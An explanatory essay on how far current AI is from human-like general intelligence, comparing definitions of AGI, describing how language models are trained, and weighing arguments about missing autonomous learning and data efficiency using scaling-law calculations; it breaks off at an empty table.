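# How far current AI is from human-like general intelligence

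## What is general intelligence, and how do today's AI systems learn?

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Many researchers still think general intelligence is far off, because these systems lack every toddler's ability to keep learning from new experiences. Whether they are right depends on what general intelligence is and how the systems learn their skills.

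In its broadest sense, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability to do, or learn to do, the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. Narrow competence, by contrast, is skill on tasks close to those in a system's training, and it may not carry over to other tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper that almost nobody noticed. Four years later, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the researcher Shane Legg, who did not know of that paper, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book's description of AGI included learning to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. The term has since spread far beyond research, and at least four definitions are in use.

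### Four definitions, four distances

The plainest definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people at nearly everything they do with their minds. METR, a group that tests AI models, describes it as matching or exceeding human-level capabilities across "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ by individual, culture, schooling and the tools they have, and that nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a way to add up the results. People are also not general problem-solvers in any formal sense. This seems right mathematically, but it matters less in practice, since a tester can choose and name a comparison group.

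The answer depends heavily on the definition chosen, though. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser distinguishes how broad a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict text) were broad but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, cares mainly about breadth, and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. By their definition, AI has had general intelligence for years, but if an AGI must equal a specialist at every task, much more remains to be done.

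A different approach borrows from psychology and compares a system with people one mental ability at a time. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities, which includes reasoning, working memory and visual processing, comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built that theory from more than a century of human test results by looking for scores that rise and fall together. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

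Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten abilities, though they divide them differently and include attention and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The system's results are then converted to a percentile for each ability. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each ability, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone.

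With a profile of this kind, the weakest ability matters more than the average, which can rise quickly while one ability doesn't improve. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired because it has no long-term memory. OpenAI's GPT-5 had this gap, scoring 57% overall in their assessment but zero for storing new memories.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, how far AI is from AGI depends on what employers pay for, and the charter's wording does not exclude physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this approach because a narrow product, such as the iPhone, can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They also cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had at one point treated $100 billion in profit as the mark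 of AGI. The definition can also be too strict, since it would exclude a machine that could learn as well as a toddler but had not yet learned a job. OpenAI now relies less on the term. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026 that AGI no longer had a role in the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a concept for its mission, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu.

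The definition closest to the toddler puzzle comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, whose 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet argued that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, almost any system can become good at a given task, so its score on that task is weak evidence of how it would handle another. ARC Prize, which runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, similarly defines AGI in its *ARC-AGI Series* as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

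Chollet's formal definition of intelligence has four parts. The scope is the set of tasks considered. Priors are what the learner already knows or assumes before it meets a task, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is the size of the step from that experience to the situations in which the learner must then perform. Intelligence is roughly this difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience, averaged over the tasks in scope. If two players start with the same priors and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

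ARC Prize's tests contain no English and require no specialist knowledge. They rely only on what ARC Prize calls core knowledge, the mental building blocks that people have at birth or acquire very early, so that neither people nor AI systems get credit for what they have read.

### One system, several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much definitions of AGI can differ. Brockman said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

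In an unfamiliar, game-like environment without instructions, Astra makes up its own notation to keep track of what it finds. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in ARC Prize's tests, so it passes if intelligence is measured by how efficiently a system learns within the game. But Huxiu reports that the notation disappears once the task is over and Astra cannot build on it in the next one, which is a failure under a definition that includes storing new memories.

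The result is less clear under the economic definition. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept, and for about 70 minutes at 80%.

How efficiently a system appears to learn also depends on when counting starts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organization counts actions because they measure how much experience of the environment a system needed. The count starts when the game begins. Joscha Bach, an early proponent of AGI research, would start much sooner. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the whole internet first. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports that ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. In the same article, the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test of AGI, given what "general"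 means.

### How developers make a model

Bach's complaint is about how AI systems are trained. Nearly all leading systems are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When the network makes an error in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the weights hold what the network has learned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn the trained network into a finished product.

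Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Developers gather huge amounts of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful content. A language model then learns by repeatedly predicting the next word of a passage. Nobody has to label the data, because the passage itself contains the right answer. Agüera y Arcas argues that a system cannot predict text well without picking up grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Predicting the last line of a detective story, for instance, takes some grasp of who did it. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

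Developers next fine-tune the base model on a smaller set of examples. These may come from one field, such as radiological images, or may show the kind of answer that users want. Developers also ask people to judge the model's outputs and train it to produce more of the kind they prefer.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the developer sets a problem whose result a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or a piece of code that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts without an example answer to copy. When an attempt passes the check, the training algorithm changes the weights to make similar attempts more likely, and when it fails, less likely. Models trained this way write out long intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and science to such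 reasoning. Developers still use this approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend.

This helps explain part of the opening puzzle. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practise writing proofs millions of times. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether someone has handled a crying child well.

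Finally, the developer builds the model into a usable system and releases it. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and filters to models. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, even if a user corrects the model many times. Helping with someone's accounts on Monday does not make the model better at accounts on Tuesday. Developers do study how people use their systems, and they often fine-tune a model further or connect it to a database of recent facts. The weights can therefore still change after release, but only in steps, when the developer chooses to update them.

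### What a released model can still pick up

Although its weights are fixed, a model can improve at a task during a session using only the material in its context window, which is called in-context learning. The context window holds everything the model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. For example, a user might describe an invented card game and play a few sample hands, and the model will then play by the rules, though the game appears nowhere in its training data. It can no longer do so once the description and sample hands are gone from the context window.

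Developers extend this ability with a harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. A harness can let the model write notes to a file and read them back in a later session. It can also give the model tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code. In the self-published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) objects that somebody still has to choose the prompt and decide what the model should look up, so people are still tuning the system, but in a different place. This objection applies more to a plain chatbot than to an agent that plans its own searches.

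Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and document search "capability contortions", meaning strengths that cover for a missing long-term memory. They argue that a long window takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and breaks down on work that builds up over days or weeks. Search retrieves facts, but facts are only part of what a person gains from experience. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They argue that brains have specialised modules too, and that outsiders often cannot separate a model from the system around it. They concede the awkward result that a system can count as more intelligent because it was given a tool, somewhat as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

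Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. If the question is what a system can get done, the notes count as learning. Whether the system learns as people do is harder to settle, and depends on how much of a skill can be written down. A recipe can be kept in a notebook, but it is less clear that a cook's sense of when the sauce is about to split can be.

### The case for "far"

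The argument that general intelligence is still a long way off comes down to four claims about systems made in this way.

1. Models need too much data. They reach their skills only after reading vastly more than any person could, and Bach expects a truly intelligent system to have read far less than people do and to learn better from it.
2. They do not learn from sensory and bodily experience. A toddler pushes a cup off the table and watches what happens, whereas a language model mostly trains on records that other people left behind. Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement and touch out of their definition, so this claim concerns how intelligence comes about more than what belongs on the scorecard.
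3. They stop learning once released. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, an article about an earlier generation of models, describes their store of knowledge as frozen. It cites Goertzel's "robot college student test", which such systems fail because nobody can put them through college, or even nursery school.
4. They rely on shortcuts where people abstract. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often works; an abstraction drops the detail and keeps what many cases share, so that it also applies to new ones. From the outside the two can look identical. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recalls Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was in fact responding to nonverbal cues from people.

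## Why do some researchers think a kind of learning is missing?

No current AI system runs its own learning, and this may be the single cause behind the complaints about data, bodily experience and learning after release. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) makes this argument most fully. Emmanuel Dupoux is a cognitive scientist, Jitendra Malik works on computer vision, and Yann LeCun helped to develop the neural networks that recognise images. All three were at Meta when they did the work.

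These researchers compare AI with a toddler who has a new toy. She might bang it on the floor, copy another child, follow her father's instructions, or daydream about what else it could do. Nobody has to tell her when to switch between these ways of learning. In AI, they are mostly separate techniques, each with its own data, and engineers combine them in a fixed order found by trial and error. Dupoux and his co-authors say that AI developers have "outsourced" learning to human experts, and that a released model learns essentially nothing. The claim about released models is too strong if in-context learning counts as learning.

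Lacking this kind of learning causes practical problems when the world stops resembling the training data. Real life keeps changing and producing cases that nobody collected, so a larger training set can't fully solve the problem. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, give the example of an image classifier trained on one hospital's scans. It does worse at another hospital, with different scanners and patients, and cannot correct itself, whereas a doctor who changed jobs would adjust. Their paper grew out of a workshop of about seventy researchers and program managers, so the worry extends well beyond LeCun's circle. They think scaling alone, meaning larger models with more data and computing power, is unlikely to close the gap.

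### Learning by watching

Dupoux and his co-authors call learning from observation System A. For example, six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones. By nine months, they have specialised in human faces and lost this ability with monkeys. They learn this without rewards, by seeing many people and picking up the patterns.

The AI counterpart is self-supervised learning, in which a network predicts hidden or future parts of raw data. It starts with a sample from the data, such as a sentence. A procedure called a task generator splits the sample into an input, xᵢₙ, and a target, xₜₐᵣ. In pretraining on text, the input is the passage so far and the target is the next word. The network f, with weights θ, produces an output from the input, and a loss function L measures how badly the output misses the target. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss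 as small as possible:

minimise over θ: E[ L( f(xᵢₙ; θ), xₜₐᵣ ) ]

Here E means the average over all the data. This method copes well with enormous datasets and can discover useful abstractions in them. But the formula takes the data as given, so someone has to supply the data and design the task generator. A system that only observes also struggles to tell causation from correlation. It may learn that umbrellas and wet streets go together, but it cannot open an umbrella to see whether the street gets wet.

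### Learning by doing

System B means learning from action, and the standard example is learning to walk. Babies roll, crawl, stand up and fall over until something works, rather than starting by copying the way adults walk.

In the mathematical version, the world is in some state sₜ at each time step t, and the learner takes an action aₜ. The learner's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. Each action brings a reward r, which may be zero, and moves the world to a new state. The learner tries to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, J:

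J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The sum runs to some final step T. E is again an average, because the same action can have different outcomes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

This kind of learning can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated and cope with results that arrive late. But it needs a huge number of attempts, and it needs a clearly specified reward, which everyday life rarely provides. The number of possible combinations of movements also grows exponentially with the number of ways to move, and a robot or animated body may have 200 to 300.

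Learning by watching and learning by acting can help each other. Watching can produce a world model, an internal model of how the environment will change, which the learner can use to rehearse an action before trying it. Poor predictions can also serve as a reward for curiosity, because they show where there is something to learn. Acting gives the learner better data to watch, as when a child turns a toy over to see its back.

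Some game-playing programs already combine the two and play better than people, but engineers decide in advance how the parts fit together. Imitation shows why that is a limitation. A child who watches her mother tie a shoelace sees someone else's hands, larger than hers and from the wrong side. She has to work out which of her own movements would have the same effect, probably by going back and forth between watching and trying. Robotics researchers often avoid this problem by having a person operate the robot remotely, so the recording contains the robot's own motor commands. That works, but it limits how many skills they can add.

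### The controller

The proposed architecture therefore has a third part, System M, for "meta-control". It monitors a few summary signals rather than processing images or moving limbs. These signals include prediction error and uncertainty and, for a robot, perhaps energy level or damage. System M uses them to select what to learn from, what to reward, and which parts of the system should be learning or only running. It is itself a policy that maps internal states to internal actions.

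Sleep is the most extreme example of such control in animals. The brain blocks most signals from the senses and to the muscles while it replays memories and keeps learning from them. A machine with a System M might likewise try a task, detect that its errors had stopped falling, look for someone to copy, and later practise on stored memories.

Dupoux and colleagues would fix the controller's rules at birth. This seems odd, since people learn how to study, and they admit that it may sound extreme. But they argue that a fixed controller can still support advanced kinds of learning. For instance, if its rules treat whatever someone points at as worth learning, a great deal of teaching can follow. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a dissertation on how people learn to manage their own thinking, argues instead that the system should learn such control and make it automatic through practice.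 Both agree that language models cannot yet refine their own strategies over time without human involvement.

It is unclear how much a controller would help. In principle, a learner that chooses its own data can need vastly less of it, and the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* grants that this could explain the entire gap between children and machines. But the things children choose to look at don't seem very informative. If they aren't, a machine that chose its data as a child does might gain less than is possible in theory.

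Parts of System M already exist. Some programs request the examples for which their predictions are least certain, and others replay the experiences for which their predictions were furthest off. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes software that monitors a model's training as it happens and corrects it within set limits. Nobody has combined such parts into one controller that determines what to learn, why and how.

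### Evolution in place of engineers

Building these systems raises a chicken-and-egg problem. System A needs the data that good actions produce, System B needs a decent picture of the world in order to act, and System M needs reliable error signals from both. Animals avoid this problem because evolution gives them systems that already work to some extent.

The proposal copies this with two loops. A set of numbers, φ, serves as the genome. It specifies the starting state of Systems A and B, along with the fixed rules of System M. In the inner loop, the agent lives a simulated life, and A and B learn from it under M's control. A fitness function then scores the agent's performance over that life. The outer loop adjusts φ so that the next agents score better. People would design only the environments and the fitness function.

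According to the paper, human researchers currently do the work of System M. They try a training recipe, see how the model turns out, and publish or pass on what worked. The outer loop would automate this, but the search would need millions of simulated lives because a whole lifetime counts as one data point. Each life would itself contain millions of data points. The simulators would have to be realistic and run much faster than real time.

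Nobody has built the proposed system, and the paper contains no experiment that tests it. Dupoux and his co-authors call it a "tentative blueprint" and think that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are "probably decades away". The evolutionary route in particular is also open to some doubt. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about brain-like AI, points out that people designed every large-scale learning algorithm now known, from the perceptron of the 1950s to the transformer behind today's language models, while blind search has at most tuned a few settings.

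### Where the idea came from

Alan Turing suspected in 1950 that building a child machine and educating it would be easier than simulating an adult mind directly. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) also drew on the comparison with children, and listed abilities that machines lacked. From early in life, people have simple expectations about objects and about other people's goals. They also build causal models of what they see and combine parts of old ideas into new ones.

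Their best-known example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A DeepMind network called DQN practised for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two. An improved version eventually did much better, but after 231 hours it had reached only 46% of the gamer's score. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and matched the gamer within 20 minutes. They could also have switched at once to a different aim, such as the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

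A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because a person brings years of experience to the game, while the network starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine that learns like a person shouldn't either.

*Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), by a DeepMind group that included Shane Legg, accepted most of the list but objected to building the ingredients in by hand. It argued that a programmer who tells a machine that letters consist of pen strokes is lending it the programmer's own "pretraining". That may work for letters, but it is harder to imagine anyone writing down a comparable model of Japanese cuisine or ice skating. The group wanted autonomous agents that build their own models of the world. Dupoux and his co-authors now make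 a similar complaint about the whole industry, where engineers no longer program the knowledge itself but still program how machines acquire it.

Yann LeCun, one of those authors, had already proposed an agent organised around a world model in a June 2022 position paper (LeCun, 2022). Earlier that year, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) reported his remark that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Slides from a talk by LeCun list the agent's modules: one estimates the state of the world, one predicts what comes next, one measures "discomfort", and one looks for the best actions. A "configurator", which looks similar to the later System M, sets up the other modules for each task.

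Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, instead blame AI's dependence on human data. Text good enough to improve a strong model is running out, and it can't contain discoveries that people haven't made. Human ratings also limit what a model can learn, because a rater may mark down a strategy that is better than any the rater knows. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over months or years and are rewarded based on results. A health assistant, for example, would learn from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, whereas today it might learn from an expert's judgment of whether its advice sounds right.

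Their evidence comes partly from AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The theorems that AI systems have proved since then fit this account well, but they are weaker evidence that AI can do without human data, because the leading models still start with pretraining on it. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying an approach that uses no pretraining or human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital.

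Researchers who agree that AI systems need to learn from their own experience can disagree about how long this will take. Some expect it to take decades. Silver and Sutton think the change has begun and that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation, so they do not conclude that general intelligence is far off.

### The driving challenge

The objection to the Frostbite comparison also applies to LeCun's example of a teenager who learns to drive with 20 hours of lessons, because the teenager has already spent many years learning about objects, roads and other people. Byrnes makes a version of the comparison that accounts for that earlier learning.

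Byrnes imagines giving a general-purpose learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching videos and reading books, and then 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He claims that no algorithm known today would then drive as well as a person. If one could, somebody would surely have used it, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done to build self-driving cars.

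The fact that nobody has done this does not prove that a kind of learning is missing. Eighteen simulated years might be very expensive, and the finished model might be too large for a car's computer. Byrnes rejects both explanations. Samuel Knoche, whose essay on data efficiency prompted the exchange, thinks model size matters a good deal. He agrees that AGI does not exist yet, but he doubts that the missing algorithms will look very exotic. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving.

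That would be impressive, but the system would still have learned to drive by driving. Byrnes is asking for general experience that makes a new skill quick to learn, and Knoche accepts that a few ideas for this are still missing. The challenge seems to belong in the debate because it allows the machine a childhood's worth of experience, and Byrnes still expects it to fail.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and offers the human brain as proof that one can exist. The genome is too small to hold a very complicated design, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet the human brain invented farming, computers and rockets. If the design is that simple, somebody could find it, and a much more capable kind of AI could then appear suddenly and run on far less computing power than today's models need.

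Steady progress in language models would not change Byrnes's mind, because he expects them to stay bad at some important things however good they become at others. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he compares them to chess engines, which get stronger with every release but are never going to take over the world. How testable his view is depends on which things he lists, and learning to drive in 30 hours would be a good one to include.

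Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks something fundamental is missing and concludes that AGI is nowhere near. Like Chollet, Bouchard ties general intelligence to learning quickly from little data. In Bouchard's view, nobody knows how to give a machine that ability, and more computing power won't provide it. Many skills also leave few records to train on. For example, recordings of psychotherapy sessions are scarce because of privacy, even for people studying to become therapists.

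What a skill requires can change over time. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, but its win rate then levelled off. Some leading players suspect this happened because they played it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses, while it learned nothing about theirs. This is anecdotal, but it illustrates the difference between having a skill and being able to maintain it.

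In late 2025, Bouchard could still ask why language models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and took this as a sign that they barely generalise beyond their training data. By October 2026, Zador and colleagues were listing solutions to open problems in mathematics among the achievements of current AI. Bouchard's inference about generalisation therefore no longer holds, but the point about slow learning doesn't depend on it.

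### Does "missing" mean "far"?

An algorithm that does not exist today could be one year away or fifty. The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems, including continual learning and planning at several levels of detail, and concludes that AGI will take as long as solving them does, which is hard to predict. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt anyone who is confident that the wait will be long or short.

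A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* offers a better argument for a long wait. Neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one, so if language models fall short, there is little reason to expect something much better within five or ten years. This is a fair starting guess, but even if an idea takes a long time to find, putting it to use can take very little. For example, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a central part of training at the leading developers during 2025.

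Arguably, the missing learner also already exists, if the learner is taken to be the whole company and not only the model. Engineers study where a model fails, collect data, change how it is trained and release a better one. Dupoux and his co-authors practically concede this when they say that researchers are today's System M. Companies have clearly learned a great deal this way in the past few years, and their progress may be the right thing to measure for someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do next year.

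Retraining is a poor substitute for learning on the job in other ways too. The lessons come late, and they are mostly ones that matter to many customers. A company won't retrain a model because one hospital's scanner has a quirk, whereas a nurse on the ward would learn about it in a morning. The company also still depends on its staff unless AI takes over their part of the work.

The history of language processing is harder to reconcile with the view that an ingredient is missing. In 2016, Lake and colleagues listed speech recognition and language understanding among the things that people did better than machines. Their wider list included learning to learn, the ability to use earlier learning to pick up new tasks quickly. Nobody built a special module for this into today's language models. Their in-context learning came from pretraining on a great deal of text. A user can now give a model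 a new goal in one sentence, which is roughly the flexibility that DQN lacked when playing Frostbite.

In 2019, Richard Sutton named this pattern the "bitter lesson". As The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises it, researchers keep building their own insights into machines, and general methods with enormous computing power keep outperforming those machines. This record is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of confident lists of what AI lacks.

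But scale worked on language because people had already written so much of it down, and no comparable record exists of what a first week in a particular job is like. Frostbite has also remained surprisingly hard for AI. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, beat the human average across 26 Atari games after about two hours' play on each, but still scored below people on Frostbite. Sutton's lesson was about methods that learn for themselves, which is why he now wants machines to get their data from experience rather than from people.

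## How much more data do AI systems need than people?

A leading AI model trains on between fifty thousand and a million times as many words as a person takes in before adulthood. This is the most quoted evidence that machines learn less well than people. But the ratio depends heavily on what counts as data, and by one way of counting, people take in more than the model does.

### Counting the words

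The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, someone awake 16 hours a day takes in roughly 200 million words in 18 years. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and English text has about four tokens for every three words, so the difference between words and tokens matters little at this scale.

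Patel's description of the gap as close to a millionfold holds only near the top of his range, at about 200 trillion tokens. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and 200,000 at 40 trillion, the size of the largest corpus listed for an open model in Samuel Knoche's essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*.

Changing the assumptions about the person matters less. Someone who read books for an hour a day for ten years would add about 55 million words, which lowers the ratio by only a fifth. Counting words only up to about age 12 gives perhaps 100 million, which doubles the ratio.

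*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a contest first held in 2023, put the gap in data between AI systems and people at a factor of roughly 1,000 to 10,000. The gap has grown since then because companies have trained models on more text, not because the models have become worse learners.

A ratio of data amounts also doesn't account for how much each learner learns. A frontier model learns law, medicine and dozens of programming languages, which no teenager does. Researchers have tried two fairer comparisons, one that fixes the level of ability and compares the data needed, and one that fixes the amount of data and compares the resulting abilities.

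### Would a bigger model need less?

People may need less data than AI systems simply because the human brain is larger than any current model, and bigger models learn more from each token. Patel puts the brain at about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a frontier model at roughly 5 trillion weights.

Scaling laws make it possible to estimate how much size could help. These are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The best known comes from a 2022 DeepMind paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, and researchers call it the Chinchilla law after the model that the group trained with it:

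L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited data. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the runs.

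Training a model takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D. On a fixed budget, 1% more weights therefore means about 1% less data. Adding 1% to N shrinks the size penalty by about α% of its value, while taking 1% off D raises the data penalty by about β% of its value. The best split, which researchers call compute-optimal, is the point where these two effects cancel:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

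The size penalty is then β/α times the data penalty, so the two add up to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β.

Now suppose the model is infinitely large. Its size penalty is zero, so it can afford a bigger data penalty and still reach the same loss. If it needs D′ tokens to do so, then:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The result doesn't depend on A or B. With the 2022 constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the infinite model needs about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to 10. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the software used for the original fit had stopped too early. Its own fit, with α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, gives a factor of about 7.1.

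So if a compute-optimal model needs 10 trillion tokens, an infinitely large one would still need more than a trillion, or about 6,000 times as many as a person encounters. Knoche estimates that the brain has about 15 times as many synapses as one of the largest current models is rumoured to have weights. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, the formula implies that this difference in size would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about four.

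This calculation starts from a model with the best balance of size and data, which is around 20 tokens per weight. Companies often train smaller models on much more data per weight, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes ratios of 2,000 tokens per weight, and the formula gives a much larger reduction in data for such models. To match a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, an infinitely large model would need about 80 times less data with the original constants and about 170 times less with the re-fitted ones. Even the larger reduction leaves about 90 billion tokens, which is about 450 times as many as a person gets.

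The constants depend on the training runs used to fit them. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) raises the sum of the two penalties to a further power, because size and data turn out to interact. That power cancels out of the derivation above, so the same expression for the saving applies. With the constants from *Skaling*, the saving is a factor of about 7.7 on one set of runs and about 2.7 on another. The older formula, fitted to the first set, gives about 14.

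### What the formula leaves out

All these factors describe one family of methods, in which a network learns to predict text and mostly sees each passage once. The formula is also least reliable for huge models trained on little data, which is the case that matters here. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five training runs from their main fit because those runs had very few tokens per weight and unusually high losses.

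Kim and colleagues studied this case. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as Patel's typical person takes in, but put no limit on computing power. Under the standard recipe, large models fitted the training text too closely and did worse on new text, so a model with 1.4 billion weights performed worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this by penalizing large weights up to 30 times more strongly than usual. The loss then fell steadily with model size, with an exponent of 1.02, compared with 0.34 for Chinchilla. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the full recipe needs 5.17 times less data than the standard one.

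So the constants partly reflect how people have chosen to train models. Companies have had little reason to train on less text, since more of it was cheap. Knoche points out that reading the same text four times is almost as good as reading four times as much text. He also describes a method in which a model writes new documents based on related ones in its training data. This recovered up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text. Most such methods use more computing power to make up for having less data, which is becoming more attractive. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and the computing power used for pretraining quadruples.

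Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The formula doesn't establish this, because nobody has worked out where people would fall on the curve. One reader of Patel's essay objected that people would be far worse than language models at predicting the next token, so loss is an unfair way to compare them. Another noted that a small fall in loss could bring a sudden jump in some skill, such as learning from a few examples. Both objections seem right, but the calculation still shows that making today's models bigger, without changing anything else, would not let them learn from as little text as a child does.

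### Evolution and the senses

The count of words a person encounters starts at birth, but human learning arguably began hundreds of millions of years earlier, through evolution. On this view, evolution corresponds to an AI model's pretraining, and childhood only to its fine-tuning.

The genome is too small for evolution to have set the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so holds two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses would take about 19 terabytes, or 25,000 times what the genome holds.

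Evolution could have passed on something more compact, such as a good learning rule or innate rewards like curiosity. Patel accepts this, and an experiment that Knoche describes suggests that a compact head start can help. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on patterns from cellular automata, grids whose cells change according to simple rules, before showing it any text. About 160 million tokens of these patterns, which contain no words, made the network learn language a modest 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. They helped more than starting with ten times as much ordinary web text.

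Patel's better reply is that even if pretraining only makes up for what evolution gave people, models still need large amounts of data for each new skill afterwards. An educated person, by contrast, can learn another programming language without being taught by a hundred professors.

Counting words leaves out everything else that children see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that, with sensory input included, a person takes in the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Knoche gets a far higher figure from vision alone. An optic nerve has about a million fibres, and measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each carries around 10 bits a second. He adds only 20% for the second eye because it sees mostly the same scene. Over 200 million waking seconds, up to age 12, this comes to about 2.4 quadrillion bits, or about 15 times the information in a corpus of 40 trillion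 tokens (about 160 trillion bits).

| What counts as the person's data | Amount | Compared with 40 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
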